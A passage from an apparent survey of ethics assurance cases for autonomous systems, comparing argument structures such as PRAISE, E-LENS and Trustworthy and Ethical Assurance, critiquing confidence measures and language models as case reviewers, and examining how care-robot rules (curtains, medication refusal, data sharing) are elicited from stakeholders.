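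Thresholds are a related problem. Safety engineers have long experience of deciding how much risk of physical injury to tolerate, but Porter and colleagues do not know what the limits should be for psychological harm, lost privacy, discrimination or economic exclusion, or whether such limits exist. They also leave open what counts as an undue constraint on autonomy, even though such a constraint on people who bear risk is one of the problems that stop deployment. Two careful teams assessing the same robo-taxi with the same evidence could therefore reach opposite conclusions.

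They suggest that authors record these uncertainties in the matrices and consider them when looking for equilibrium. Recording uncertainty is more honest than giving a precise number that nobody can defend. But it puts a heavy burden on participants in the final discussion, who would have to deal with everything the earlier stages failed to settle.

Porter and colleagues also ask who should count as affected. People mined the minerals in the cars, and the software may depend on images that low-paid workers labelled. Future generations may have to live with the environmental effects. A team that tries to consider all these people may never finish, but if it leaves them out, it could approve a service that depends on serious harm elsewhere. The paper does not say where to set the limit. It calls for worked examples to test the pattern, and the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Principles-Based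 Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* mentions one such trial, on a clinical voice agent called Dora.

PRAISE deliberately leaves out responsibility. Porter and colleagues consider it too complex to treat alongside the other principles, partly because it involves distinct legal methods, but they imagine that a separate responsibility argument could eventually be connected to PRAISE. Until then, a city could have a complete and persuasive case for its robo-taxis without having settled who must answer to a pedestrian injured by one of them.

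## Other argument structures, and the limits of argument as evidence

A PRAISE case has to show that nobody affected by a system could reasonably object to its use. Other researchers have proposed ethics cases with narrower main claims, and disagree about who should decide what the argument has to cover.

### Informing users and tracing developers' choices

Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar of Mälardalen University in Sweden made an early proposal in *Agent-centred Approach for Assuring Ethics in Dependable Service Systems* (2017). They noticed that regulators get a clear, structured argument about a product's safety, while its users get ambiguous documents. In their view, safety standards already reflect society's ethics, and each user should judge the rest by their own moral code. The main claim of their ethics case is therefore that the developer has made users sufficiently aware of every ethically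 challenging decision that the system makes or enables.

The developer looks for these decisions in existing safety and security analyses and gives each one a sensitivity level from 0 to 6. The starting level is 0 if an average user knows about the decision, what triggers it and what follows from it, and 4 if the user doesn't know about the decision at all. The developer adds 1 if the system makes the decision and 2 if a third party does, because users have less influence over such decisions. For example, a car might slow down to the speed limit by itself while the driver, who didn't know it could do this, is taking a sick passenger to hospital. That decision scores 4 + 1 = 5. The proposed evidence that the developer has dealt with this decision is a page in the manual, a guidebook for sellers and a sticker on the dashboard.

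A sticker shows only that the developer tried to inform drivers. For a health monitor, Šljivo, Lisova and Afshar suggest the better method of interviewing randomly chosen users about what they understood, but they do not say how much awareness is enough. Their main claim is also deliberately weak, because they want to leave moral judgement to the user. A robot could lock its user indoors and still satisfy the claim if the user knew it would. Pedestrians and other people who do not use the system would have to rely on the safety standards.

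Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, leave more to the developer. The main claim in their argument is that the vehicle behaves, and continues to behave, in a way that is ethically appropriate for its environment. They focus mostly on choices between risks. UK law requires developers to make the overall risk as low as reasonably practicable, but several designs may meet this standard and distribute the risk differently. For instance, a more sensitive object detector misses fewer obstacles but makes the car brake more often for things that are not there. Developers who choose between such designs on ethical grounds have had no established way to record their reasons.

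Menon and Alexander offer ten "risk profiles" for this purpose. One gives priority to rare catastrophes, another to a particular group such as children. Two concern fairness, but they can favour different designs. Suppose human drivers injure ten cyclists and four passengers a year, and two designs for a driverless car would each reduce the total to eight. *Fairness in improvement* favours the design that cuts both figures by three, leaving seven cyclists and one passenger injured, while *fairness in outcome* favours the one that leaves four of each injured.

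The rest of Menon and Alexander's case traces the chosen profile into the design. It has to show that the developers have specified their ethical requirements, preserved the intent of those requirements in the detailed design, satisfied them, and dealt with any later behaviour that conflicts with them. Menon and Alexander adapted these four principles from a British defence standard for safety.

Menon and Alexander deliberately do not say which ethics to adopt. A company can record that it wants fewer accidents in order to protect its reputation, and outsiders can see this and object. But one sub-claim requires the vehicle's ethics to comply with the legal, social and ethical norms of the place where it drives. The moral force of the case depends almost entirely on this sub-claim, because someone can trace a bad principle into a design just as carefully as a good one. Menon and Alexander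 left a working case study for later.

### Starting from requirements or from participants

The main claim of the argument in *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) is that an AI model meets defined ethical requirements, which should reflect what its users care about. Zhou and Chen adapt a hazard analysis method from safety engineering to derive the requirements. The developer lists the losses people want to avoid, the hazards that could lead to them, the actions that create those hazards and the possible causes, and then writes requirements to prevent them. The supplier submits evidence for each requirement through an online platform. An ethics validator comments on each submission until it is satisfactory, and a regulator then checks the results.

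Zhou and Chen apply this to a system that shortlists job applicants. They describe the procedure but report no measurements, so the example cannot show that shortlisting became fairer. They define "users" as those who rely on the AI to inform their decisions, which in recruitment means the employer's staff. The applicants, who have most to lose from a biased shortlist, belong to none of the seven stakeholder groups except perhaps the general public.

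Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, a method and open-source tool from researchers at the Alan Turing Institute and York, lets participants choose the ethical goal and build the argument themselves. People affected by a system can use the tool, although its creators expect it to interest mainly developers. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to software that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The argument's main claim is that the software is fair.

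They interpret fairness broadly. Their map of the argument covers twelve stages, from planning the project to updating or withdrawing the software, and includes fairness to clinicians as well as patients. If a hospital expects clinicians to monitor the software, for example, the case has to include a reason why this extra work is fair to them, perhaps that they get time off other duties. Different claims need different evidence. Minutes of meetings might show that a diverse team planned the project, whereas a claim about equal error rates needs statistics.

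The example is most useful where Kaas and colleagues question ordinary technical choices. The software's developers trained it on 42,000 patient records from Bradford. They filled gaps in the records with averages from other patients, picked popular algorithms and used the default performance measures of a software package. Kaas and colleagues say that these choices are not necessarily unfair but that a case would have to justify them. If clinics recorded weight less often for one ethnic group, the averages could hide real differences between that group and other patients. The default measures give overall performance, so they would not reveal this. Kaas and colleagues call their map a proof of concept. They identify the claims that need evidence, but they do not complete the case or establish that the software is fair.

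In the BIG Argument, Habli and colleagues try to connect ethics with engineering. They use PRAISE for trade-offs between safety and other principles. A second argument, from the SACE method, covers the safety of the whole system in its surroundings, and a third, from the AMLAS method, covers components that learn from data. A fourth covers general-purpose models such as chatbots. In one of their examples, software recommends treatment for sepsis. The clinical claim is that the software will not needlessly suggest a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. This depends on the technical claim that training penalised such suggestions. If a test later undermines the technical claim, the people responsible for the clinical one need to know.

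This arrangement suits the ALMI home-care robot, since its rule about a person on the floor is useless if the robot cannot detect a fall. But joining arguments together does not strengthen the weakest of them, so the ethical part of a BIG case still has all the difficulties of PRAISE, including the lack of agreed thresholds.

### Two arguments that a robot respects autonomy

Suppose the ALMI team wants to support the claim that "the robot respects the user's autonomy". The table uses invented details to show how the argument might go under two of these approaches.

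| | Following Šljivo and colleagues | Following Zhou and Chen |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Decisions that the robot, the user and third parties make | Losses that users want to avoid |
| Example | The robot calls for help when the smoke alarm sounds, without asking, and the call centre keeps a recording | The user loses control over who enters the flat, because the robot misheard a refusal and called for help |
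| What the team must show | The user knows that these things happen, when they happen and what follows | The robot recognises refusals and obeys them |
| Likely evidence | Interviews in which users explain what the robot will do | Speech-recognition tests with people whose speech is unclear, which an ethics validator then accepts |

The first argument could succeed for a robot that ignores every refusal, provided the user knows this. The second could succeed even if the user is surprised when burnt toast brings a fire crew, unless someone had listed such surprises as a loss. PRAISE has sub-goals for both informed consent and undue constraint, so it would in principle catch either problem. It has no comparable procedure for finding the particular decisions or causes, but a team writing a PRAISE case could borrow one from either approach.

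### A well-formed diagram and a true claim

All these structures produce diagrams or lists that look orderly, and readers can easily mistake that order for truth. In their example, Šljivo and colleagues give the car's speed-control decision level 5 in a table but level 2 in the argument diagram. The diagram is well formed with either number, so its form doesn't show which is correct.

Zhou and Chen's analysis of explanations has a more serious gap. They start from the constraint that an AI system must not give a wrong explanation of its output, and derive four sample requirements from it. The system should display explanations, display a score for how faithful they are, confirm that suitable data went into the scoring, and document its methods. Each requirement is sensibly connected to the constraint, but a system could meet all four and still show users a wrong explanation next to a low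 score.

Evidence has a similar problem. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) insist that evidence is not the same as an artefact, such as a document attached to a claim. A report on fall-detection tests supports a claim about an elderly user's flat only if the tests resembled what happens there. The notation can represent the report, but it cannot be used to check that resemblance.

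Reviewers are supposed to find such gaps. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes the four-stage review that the GSN standard uses. The reviewer identifies the argument, checks its syntax, checks whether it is expressed fully enough, and then tries to defeat it. The last stage matters most and is easy to neglect. The safety case for an air traffic control system may run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, and reviewers who have to find the argument in all this material may comment mainly on its presentation.

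### Confirmation bias and the search for doubts

An assurance case starts from the conclusion its author hopes to reach. This encourages *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a belief and overlook evidence against it. For example, Charles Haddon-Cave found that people involved in the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft widely assumed it was safe anyway. He led the official review, which Habli and colleagues cite, of the loss of a Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006. An ethics team that already likes its robot may make the same mistake, and no crash will necessarily expose it, because users who feel humiliated might just stop talking to the robot.

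Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute developed one remedy, *eliminative argumentation*. The author lists reasons why a claim might be false and tries to eliminate them, and confidence in the claim grows with each one eliminated. Assurance engineers call these reasons "defeaters", but this section calls them "doubts" to distinguish them from the "unless" clauses of SLEEC rules. A doubt may *rebut* a claim by giving a reason to think it false, or *undercut* it by showing that the evidence does not support it. A user's complaint that the robot called for help after a refusal rebuts the claim that it respects refusals. Learning that only young engineers took part in the speech tests undercuts that claim.

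Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's approach, requires this search. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the team and its reviewers must either refute each doubt or accept it as a residual doubt, and that the case is incomplete and its main claim unsupported until they have done so for every doubt. The team also needs a way to deal quickly with doubts that arise after deployment.

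This is an improvement because a reviewer can see which objections the team considered and ask about the missing ones. It works less well for ethical doubts than for technical ones. Tests can refute the objection that the robot mishears "no", but it is hard to imagine what would refute the objection that four minutes is too long to leave a frightened person on the floor. The team would probably have to accept that doubt as residual, and the developer should not be the only one to decide whether that is acceptable. The method also depends on someone in the room thinking of each doubt, which is a good reason to include people who have lived with such a robot.

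### Numbers for confidence

Some researchers would like to calculate how much confidence a case deserves, because readers may overestimate it. For example, if a claim depends on ten independent sub-claims that each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Someone who found each sub-claim fairly convincing might have guessed a much higher figure.

But the calculation needs ten probabilities and independent sub-claims. If every test used the same unrepresentative group of volunteers, that one mistake could undermine several sub-claims. Eliminative argumentation offers a simpler measure, the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. This avoids invented probabilities, but an author can improve the ratio by adding trivial doubts and dismissing them. If one of four serious doubts has been eliminated, the score is one out of four.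 Adding and dismissing six trivial doubts raises it to seven out of ten without making the robot any better.

*Certus* (2025) presents a language for such calculations that represents degrees of confidence with *fuzzy sets*, which something can belong to partly. A doubt lowers confidence in the claim it attacks, and the software checks the author's formulas against twelve rules about how doubts should count. These checks can prevent some nonsensical calculations, such as one where an objection makes a claim more credible, but they don't test whether the author's initial judgements were reasonable. Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed earlier techniques in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results.

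Ethics cases can also involve probabilities that are hard to interpret. A 90% chance that the robot recognises a refusal has a fairly definite meaning, since one could test it with many refusals. The meaning of a 90% chance that nobody could reasonably object is much less clear. It combines uncertainty about users with uncertainty about what counts as reasonable, and more tests would not reduce the second. It would be better to report the two separately, because readers could not distinguish them from a single number.

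### Whether cases improve decisions

These limits matter largely because the evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions is weak, even for safety cases. For example, the Health and Safety Executive's interviews with offshore managers recorded only what companies thought had influenced them.

There is less evidence about ethics cases. Šljivo and colleagues illustrate their method with hypothetical vehicles, as do Menon and Alexander. Kaas and colleagues sketch a case for real software, and Zhou and Chen work through a recruitment example. None of them tests whether people who read such a case make better decisions than people who don't.

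Researchers could run such a test by taking a robot with known ethical problems, giving one group of reviewers an assurance case and another group the same evidence without the argument, and counting the problems each group finds. A third group could get a misleading case, to see whether a persuasive diagram makes reviewers less critical. The results would also interest people outside robotics because, as Feakins and colleagues note, Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in the frameworks they use to manage risks from their most advanced AI models.

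### Language models as authors and reviewers

Because cases are long and expensive to write, researchers have tried giving the work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Graydon and Lehman of NASA surveyed 14 publications on this. Seven proposed generating arguments or parts of them, six proposed generating doubts, and some of the others proposed translating arguments into formal logic. Only eight tested how well the idea worked.

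Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had yet demonstrated that the technique works for full safety arguments. In four publications, researchers quizzed models about assurance notations, although the answers were in manuals on the internet. In six, researchers compared a model's output with what people had written. In one of these, they gave a model 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and human assessors judged that it completely identified more than half of the known doubts. Even the successes are hard to interpret, because the human-written examples predated the models' training and the models may have been trained on them.

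Models can also write a plausible argument about the wrong product. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) attributes this to methods that rely on a model's training instead of giving it the product's documents. The resulting arguments have valid syntax but may be unsound or factually wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) as reviewers of four published cases, including one for a pump that delivers painkillers to patients. Each model reviewed every case against four criteria separately, five times with each of three prompt styles, for a total of 960 reviews. One researcher rated every review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness.

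The models often gave detailed and sensible advice, especially when the prompt contained step-by-step instructions. All four also made basic errors. They sometimes referred to parts of an argument that did not exist, and they missed some claims that the author had left unsupported. The pump's case used the label G3 for two different claims, only one of which lacked evidence, but Gemini reported that both lacked evidence.

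Yu and colleagues could not calculate an error rate, because they had no agreed list of the faults in each case to compare the reviews with. They measured how far the models' scores agreed using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and around 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was negative in 9 of 12 combinations of criterion and prompt, and its highest value was 0.15. Some of this disagreement probably reflects differences in severity. DeepSeek-R1 generally gave the harshest scores, and a reviewer who is always one point stricter than the others lowers kappa even if they all notice the same faults.

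These models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones are far more capable, so the particular mistakes are weak evidence of what a model would do now. The missing list of faults is a more lasting problem, and human experts may not be able to supply one either. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which two safety experts reviewed model-generated doubts and agreed little about their quality. The paper proposes software that scores such doubts automatically, but consistent scores would not establish which expert was right.

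People may also lose something when they stop writing cases themselves. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes between people producing good cases because they struggle and producing them in spite of it. If struggling is how a team comes to understand its system, a model's fluent draft could improve the document but leave the team understanding the robot less well. This seems especially likely for ethics, because a model could draft a convincing account of what the taxi drivers stand to lose from a robo-taxi service, and the team might then feel less need to ask them.

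Graydon and Lehman point out that if a model writes the argument, people have to supervise the model, which is a different task from writing, and nobody knows how well they do it. They suggest comparing models with other forms of help as well as with unaided people. If models are useful because they have learned common patterns of argument and common doubts, giving human authors a set of patterns and a checklist of doubts might help about as much.

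## Human judgement: eliciting and reviewing ethical requirements

Before anyone can build an ethics case for the ALMI robot, someone has to decide what the robot should do when a person on the floor refuses help. The five-stage process and SLEEC@run.time draw on the same method for making such decisions. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains the method using a robot that helps someone at home get dressed. This robot can also monitor the user's well-being, open and close the curtains, and call a remote support team.

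### From principles to a default rule

The method has five stages. In the first, participants list the principles that matter for this robot in this setting. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties that the philosopher W. D. Ross considered basic: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice. They add principles from laws, professional codes, AI guidelines, religious texts and social customs. For the dressing robot they pick out beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and privacy.

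They do not rank these principles, because they think the importance of each depends on the situation. They also take no side in the old dispute about whether all duties derive from a single one. A utilitarian who thinks benevolence explains every duty can still agree that people should keep their promises, which is enough agreement to start writing rules.

The second stage connects principles to what the robot can do. Roboticists list its capabilities, and participants choose proxies for each principle and discuss how each capability might affect them. The proxies for autonomy are the user's assent and the user's instructions, both of which the robot can receive through voice recognition. The discussion can also expose problems with the hardware, such as using a camera to detect motion when an infrared sensor would raise fewer privacy worries. Wherever a capability affects a principle, participants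 can write a default rule, such as having the robot open the curtains whenever the user asks.

In the third stage they look for concerns, which are ways that following the default rule could undermine a principle. They also check the law. For example, if a rule depends on the robot detecting distress in someone's face or voice, the operator may have a legal duty to tell the user that it does this.

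The fourth stage deals with conflicts, in which the robot ought to do two things but can't do both. Participants judge which principle matters more in the situation and write a defeater that gives it priority. In the fifth stage, they label the rule with one or more of the SLEEC categories and record which principles it helps or harms and how severely. They then check the new version for further concerns. If they find any, they return to the third stage; otherwise, they move on to the next default rule.

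Townsend and colleagues insist that the process requires judgement at every stage. A hard case may lead participants to revise the principle they started from.

### The curtain example

If the robot opens the curtains when an undressed user tells it to, people outside may see in. Townsend and colleagues consider privacy especially important while someone is dressing, so they add a defeater that keeps the curtains closed. They then notice that the refusal might greatly upset the user, rate this psychological harm as severe, and add a second defeater.

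| Version of the rule | What the robot does for an undressed user who asks | Principles that gain | Principles that yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the curtains when the user says so | Opens them | Autonomy | Privacy |
| …unless the user is undressed | Keeps them closed and explains why | Privacy, explainability | Autonomy, psychological health |
| …unless the user is highly distressed | Opens them if the user is highly distressed, and otherwise keeps them closed | Autonomy, psychological health | Privacy |

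The last row gives the gains and losses for a highly distressed user. The two readings of multiple defeaters give the same result in this example, because both lead to opening the curtains for a distressed user who is already dressed.

The finished rule is rather odd because it has the robot protect the user's privacy against the user's wishes. The privacy at stake is mainly the user's, and most people think adults may decide who sees them undressed in their own home. The rule also rewards distress, since the robot refuses a user who calmly insists but obeys one who screams. The robot could instead point out that the user is undressed and ask whether to go ahead. That might not work for a user with severe dementia, and neighbours may also have some interest, but it would let most users decide for themselves whether to have the curtains open.

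Another of Townsend and colleagues' rules has the robot close the curtains before dressing the user unless the flat is on the third floor or above. Anyone who lives opposite a tower block could point out that people in the block may still be able to see into a flat that high.

They present the method as a proof of concept and do not describe a meeting at which users discussed curtains. The example therefore shows that the method can produce a precise rule, but not that it produces a good one. One clear advantage of the method over a list of principles is that a critic can find and dispute the exact step where privacy took priority over autonomy.

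### Four experts review nine rules

De Sanctis and colleagues used the method to write rules for AssistiveCareRobot, a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre. The centre's patients have diabetes and need to follow a strict diet and exercise programme. The researchers drafted the rules themselves, then revised them after interviews with four experts. The final nine rules cover exercise sessions, requests for patients' data, snacks, and meals.

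GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package* gives a short profile of each expert. One is an assistant professor who works on logic-based AI and formal philosophy, and another is a doctoral student who tests ethics-aware systems. The third specialises in formal verification, and the fourth in privacy technology and human-centred design. All work in computer science or closely related fields and have published on SLEEC-based approaches. The researchers used *convenience sampling*, choosing experts who were available and had collaborated with the team before. They interviewed no patients, nurses, physiotherapists or dietitians.

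Two of the researchers interviewed each expert separately for 60 to 90 minutes. The interviews were *semi-structured*, with prepared questions and room for discussion. For every rule, the interviewers asked whether it was correct and would prevent or reduce unethical behaviour, whether the right principles were attached to it, and whether its labels were right. At the end they asked whether any rules were missing.

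The experts' answers changed the rules. The first expert added a rule that the robot should encourage patients who complain of tiredness while exercising, unless they have said they prefer to exercise in silence. The first and third experts revised the rule for starting a session to cover a patient who wants the door closed for privacy when the room is too warm. The robot should now ask before it leaves the door open. The third expert proposed two more rules to cover the patient's answer, and the fourth adjusted them. The third expert also noticed that a request for data involves two people, the patient and whoever is asking, so the researchers marked whose interests each principle protects.

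The experts disagreed about one defeater in the data rule. By default the robot shares a patient's training or medical data with anyone who asks, but it must refuse and explain why if the patient has not consented or the person asking is not authorised. De Sanctis and colleagues had originally linked this refusal to autonomy. The first expert objected that it merely reflects a legal requirement, while the second and fourth thought that it preserves autonomy. The researchers sided with the first expert, and their final table links the refusal only to privacy and explainability. They do not explain why they adopted the minority view.

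The majority seems to have had the better argument. A law that requires consent may well exist to protect autonomy, so the two descriptions are compatible. In the researchers' own table, respecting a patient's consent to leave the door open counts as a gain in autonomy, and the same reasoning seems to apply to consent over medical records.

The robot behaves the same way whichever side is right, but the label could matter later. If a new law allowed hospitals to share data without consent, a team that regarded the defeater as purely legal might delete it, whereas a team that had linked it to autonomy would have a reason to keep it. The label also affects the assurance case, since someone writing a PRAISE argument would look for evidence about autonomy among the rules labelled with that principle.

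De Sanctis and colleagues report that the experts found the rules generally clear, correct and in line with ethical concerns, and that the last expert suggested only minor changes. That may mean the rules were nearly finished, or that the last expert was less critical than the others. The interviews can't show which, because the rules changed as the interviews went on, so the experts did not all judge the same version.

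The published rule for starting a session still contains a "not" that is probably a mistake. If the room is too warm, the robot asks permission to keep the door open, "unless permission was not asked", in which case it does nothing. On the chain reading that De Sanctis and colleagues use, a robot that has not yet asked would do nothing, so it would never ask. The "not" appears in both the paper and the replication package, in the clause that the experts had helped to rewrite.

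A nurse might also have questioned the mealtime rule. The robot reminds a patient who isn't ready to eat, and gently wakes one who is asleep. If the patient is in REM sleep, it informs the nurse instead, and if that patient is also at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse. Each exception applies only when the one before it does, so a patient who is awake and at the same risk just gets a reminder to eat. The robot's ordinary programming may handle this case, as De Sanctis and colleagues say it should for severe physical problems during exercise, but none of the nine rules does.

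### When a user refuses medication

The conflicts in the curtain example are resolved quickly. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) is entirely about one conflict, in which a care robot tells a user that it is time for medication and the user refuses. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, while preventing harm may favour giving the medication anyway.

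Townsend and colleagues analyse the decision with a *decision ladder*, a diagram that psychologists use to break decisions into steps. The left side runs upwards from an alert to an understanding of the situation. At the top, someone weighs the options against the goals, and the right side runs down from the choice to the action. The diagram draws on the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between automatic skills, stored rules and reasoning from knowledge. They assign the skills and rules to the robot and the reasoning to people.

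The people decide in advance which goal should win in which circumstances, and the robot later carries out their decision, calling support staff in some cases. The "interaction" in the title mostly refers to this division of labour, and the robot does not negotiate with the user. Townsend and colleagues justified the division partly by arguing that machines could not yet reason about the wider context. Current language models can discuss such cases at length, which weakens that argument but does not establish that they should have the authority to decide them.

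The analysis produces rules for four situations:

- If the medication is critical and urgent, such as an asthma inhaler, the robot administers it within a minute and calls support.
- If it is critical but less urgent, such as an antibiotic, the robot has two hours.
- If it is not critical, such as a vitamin tablet, the robot accepts the refusal and counts it.
- If the user has refused non-critical medication ten times in a row, the robot calls support and resets the count.

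The first rule has the robot give medication to someone who has just refused it. In English law, an adult with mental capacity may refuse even life-saving treatment, but none of the four rules depends on whether the user has capacity. Townsend and colleagues call their example straightforward and accept that real cases might require assessing the user's emotional or cognitive state. A doctor or lawyer would probably have raised the question of capacity first.

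The English rules also differ from the formal ones. In English, the robot should wait two hours when critical medication has moderate or low urgency. In the formal version, it has *up to* two hours, and only when the urgency is low, so the limit for medium urgency is still one minute. A patient who approved the English text would have approved something different from what the robot does. Someone therefore needs to translate the formal rules back into concrete situations and show these to the people who agreed to the English rules.

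Townsend and colleagues ask decision-makers to reason behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, as if they might turn out to be the patient. They cite experiments in which people who reasoned this way tended to choose principles that favour the worst-off. This should make a manager think harder about how it feels to be cared for by a robot, but it does not settle the conflict. Two people who both imagine being the patient may still disagree about whether it is worse to be ill or to have their wishes overruled.

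The case is hypothetical, and the paper leaves interviews with stakeholders to future work. Townsend and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the resulting choices are morally correct. The ladder records what decision-makers prefer and where their preferences affect the robot's behaviour. This is useful evidence for an assurance case, but weaker than evidence that nobody could reasonably object.

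### Deriving rules from human values

A finished SLEEC rule does not record why anyone wanted it. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* addresses this with an approach called GORE, in which engineers write down human values as goals alongside the system's ordinary goals. For each value, they record its source, the principle behind it and a proxy for it. Software then translates the goals into SLEEC rules and checks the rules for conflicts, so that people can trace each conflict back to the values that produced it.

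The GORE researchers tried this on a network of body sensors that monitors patients' vital signs and detects emergencies. One of its goals is to monitor only what the patient has authorised. The check found a conflict when a patient switches from full to partial tracking while the sensors are recording outdoors. The new consent forbids the recording, but the monitoring goal requires it to continue.

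Two experts in requirements engineering and the system's engineer then met to negotiate a solution. The engineer explained that switching off the sensors would compromise the system. The three agreed that the sensors should keep collecting data, but the system should anonymise it and transmit it differently. They removed the requirement restricting outdoor tracking.

The approach found a real conflict at the design stage, when the system is still fairly easy to change. The outcome is less reassuring, because three technical people, with no patient present, gave up the restriction meant to protect the patient's choice. Someone who refuses outdoor tracking may object to the tracking itself, even without their name attached. It is also hard to see how a system could send help to a patient whose data it had really anonymised.

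The GORE researchers distinguish "hard" ethics, such as safety, which is not negotiable, from "soft" ethics, which includes autonomy and privacy and allows trade-offs. But they list data-protection regulations as one source of the consent goal, which suggests that they were not free to negotiate at least part of that goal. The three negotiators also treated the sensors as fixed. The process that Calinescu and colleagues describe would have allowed them to go back and change the sensors or, failing that, cancel the project.

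### Who is in the room

Townsend and colleagues (2022) recommend consulting users, carers, health practitioners, advocacy groups, ethicists, lawyers, community leaders and members of the public. Published studies fall well short of this. Potential users and carers helped choose the ALMI robot's tasks, but Calinescu and colleagues do not say which stakeholders worked on its rules.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes an experiment with the most varied group of rule-writers. Its eight members included a doctor, a lawyer, a psychologist and an ethicist, and only two were engineers. They received a description of a system's capabilities and wrote rules for it in the formal language. They found this difficult and slow, partly because the software did not warn them about simple errors, such as using an event they had not defined. They often had to guess what had gone wrong. A patient with a cognitive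 impairment shouldn't have to use a notation that a lawyer and a doctor struggle with. Patients could instead react to short scenarios, and someone else could turn their reactions into rules.

Even researchers who set out to consult the people affected may mostly reach those around them. *Designing socially assistive robots* (2025) reports interviews with 17 people about robots for people with dementia. Fourteen were informal carers, one was a professional carer, one managed a care centre, and only one had dementia. The interviews took 45 minutes over Microsoft Teams or the telephone, which may suit a busy relative better than someone who has trouble following a conversation. Carers know a great deal about the people they look after, but can have different interests from them. For example, a worried daughter might want the robot to report every tablet her father refuses, even if he objects.

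Including patients may not be enough either. *REConnect* (2025) draws on software projects with community partners and concludes that people reveal the most important requirements only after they trust the team. In one project, a partner who worked with vulnerable patients thought it helped that students got to know some of them before interviewing them. This evidence comes from participants, and nobody compared it with projects that skipped the introductions. The conclusion is still plausible, particularly for a robot that will see its users undressed, because patients may not tell a stranger on a video call what they find humiliating.

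Kayal and Brinkman asked far more people about a narrower problem, conflicts over who may see a person's location on social media. Their model uses how much a user cares about values such as privacy and safety to predict how that user would want to resolve such a conflict. In a study with 396 participants, information about values significantly improved the predictions. This suggests that some conflicts do not need a single answer for everyone. The robot could learn that one user cares intensely about privacy and another about fresh air, and handle their curtains differently. The approach would be riskier for medication, because predicting what someone would choose does not establish that they consent.

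### How to record disagreement

Townsend and colleagues do not expect discussion to resolve every conflict, and they warn that it can reveal deeper disagreement than people first thought. They still think discussion is worthwhile because it identifies what people agree on and gives the result some legitimacy. If a disagreement proves irreconcilable, participants should say so and agree on a policy for proceeding.

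Their records fall slightly short of this. The table for the curtain rule shows that psychological health takes priority over privacy, but it has no field for who disagreed or why. De Sanctis and colleagues do better because they describe the dispute over the data rule and published anonymised transcripts of all four interviews. However, their final table of rules does not show that the experts disagreed.

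A better table would include each serious objection, the kind of person who made it and the reason for going ahead anyway. An author could then record these objections in the assurance case as residual doubts. For instance, if the only patient on a panel opposed a rule that everyone else supported, that would matter, but a vote or a statement that the panel broadly agreed would hide it.

### When to stop and whether another team would agree

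Townsend and colleagues say participants should stop when it is reasonably obvious that further refinement would add nothing relevant, or when it would no longer increase their confidence. Both tests depend on who takes part. Four people with similar training may run out of concerns quickly because they think of the same ones. Calinescu and colleagues list formal stopping criteria among the unsolved research problems.

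Software engineers have a rough way to estimate how many faults their reviewers have missed, and it might work for ethical concerns too. Suppose two groups examine the same rules separately. The first finds 12 concerns, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's concerns, so perhaps it found about half of all concerns. In that case, there are about 20 in total (12 × 10 ÷ 6), and the groups, which found 16 between them, missed about 4.

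The estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that every concern is equally easy to find. Two pairs of computer scientists would probably produce similar lists, which would make the estimate too low. Lists from a group of patients and a group of nurses might overlap very little, which would make it too high. Overestimating is safer because it encourages people to keep looking.

None of these studies gave two teams the same robot to see whether they would write the same rules. They probably would not, because another team could easily decide that an undressed adult may have the curtains open, and the reviewers of AssistiveCareRobot could not agree on which principle a rule served. Researchers could test this by giving several teams the same list of capabilities and comparing what their robots would do in a hundred situations. This would be more informative than comparing the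 text of the rules, since differently worded rules may have the same effect.

Some variation in the results would be acceptable, because a care home in Barcelona and one in York might reasonably want different things from a robot. It would be more worrying if the results depended mainly on who happened to be available for an interview. A robot's user could then reasonably object that a different panel would have respected their refusal.

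No team can write a set of rules that covers every situation. Townsend and colleagues cite Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. They think it would be a mistake even to try, because a rule that listed all its exceptions would be too long to learn or use. Even a simple robot that reads 20 yes-or-no measures can encounter over a million (2²⁰) combinations of them, and each new measure doubles the total. The rules also can't refer to anything the robot can't sense, such as a window cleaner outside the curtains.

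De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that their nine rules may miss ethically relevant situations. Their framework still treats the robot's state as ethically respectful whenever no rule applies, on the assumption that the rules are complete. If they are not, a situation nobody thought of counts as acceptable by default. An author who relies on such rules in an assurance case should therefore claim only that they cover a particular list of situations, and say who drew up the list.

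## Proof about the rules: finding conflicts, gaps and ambiguity

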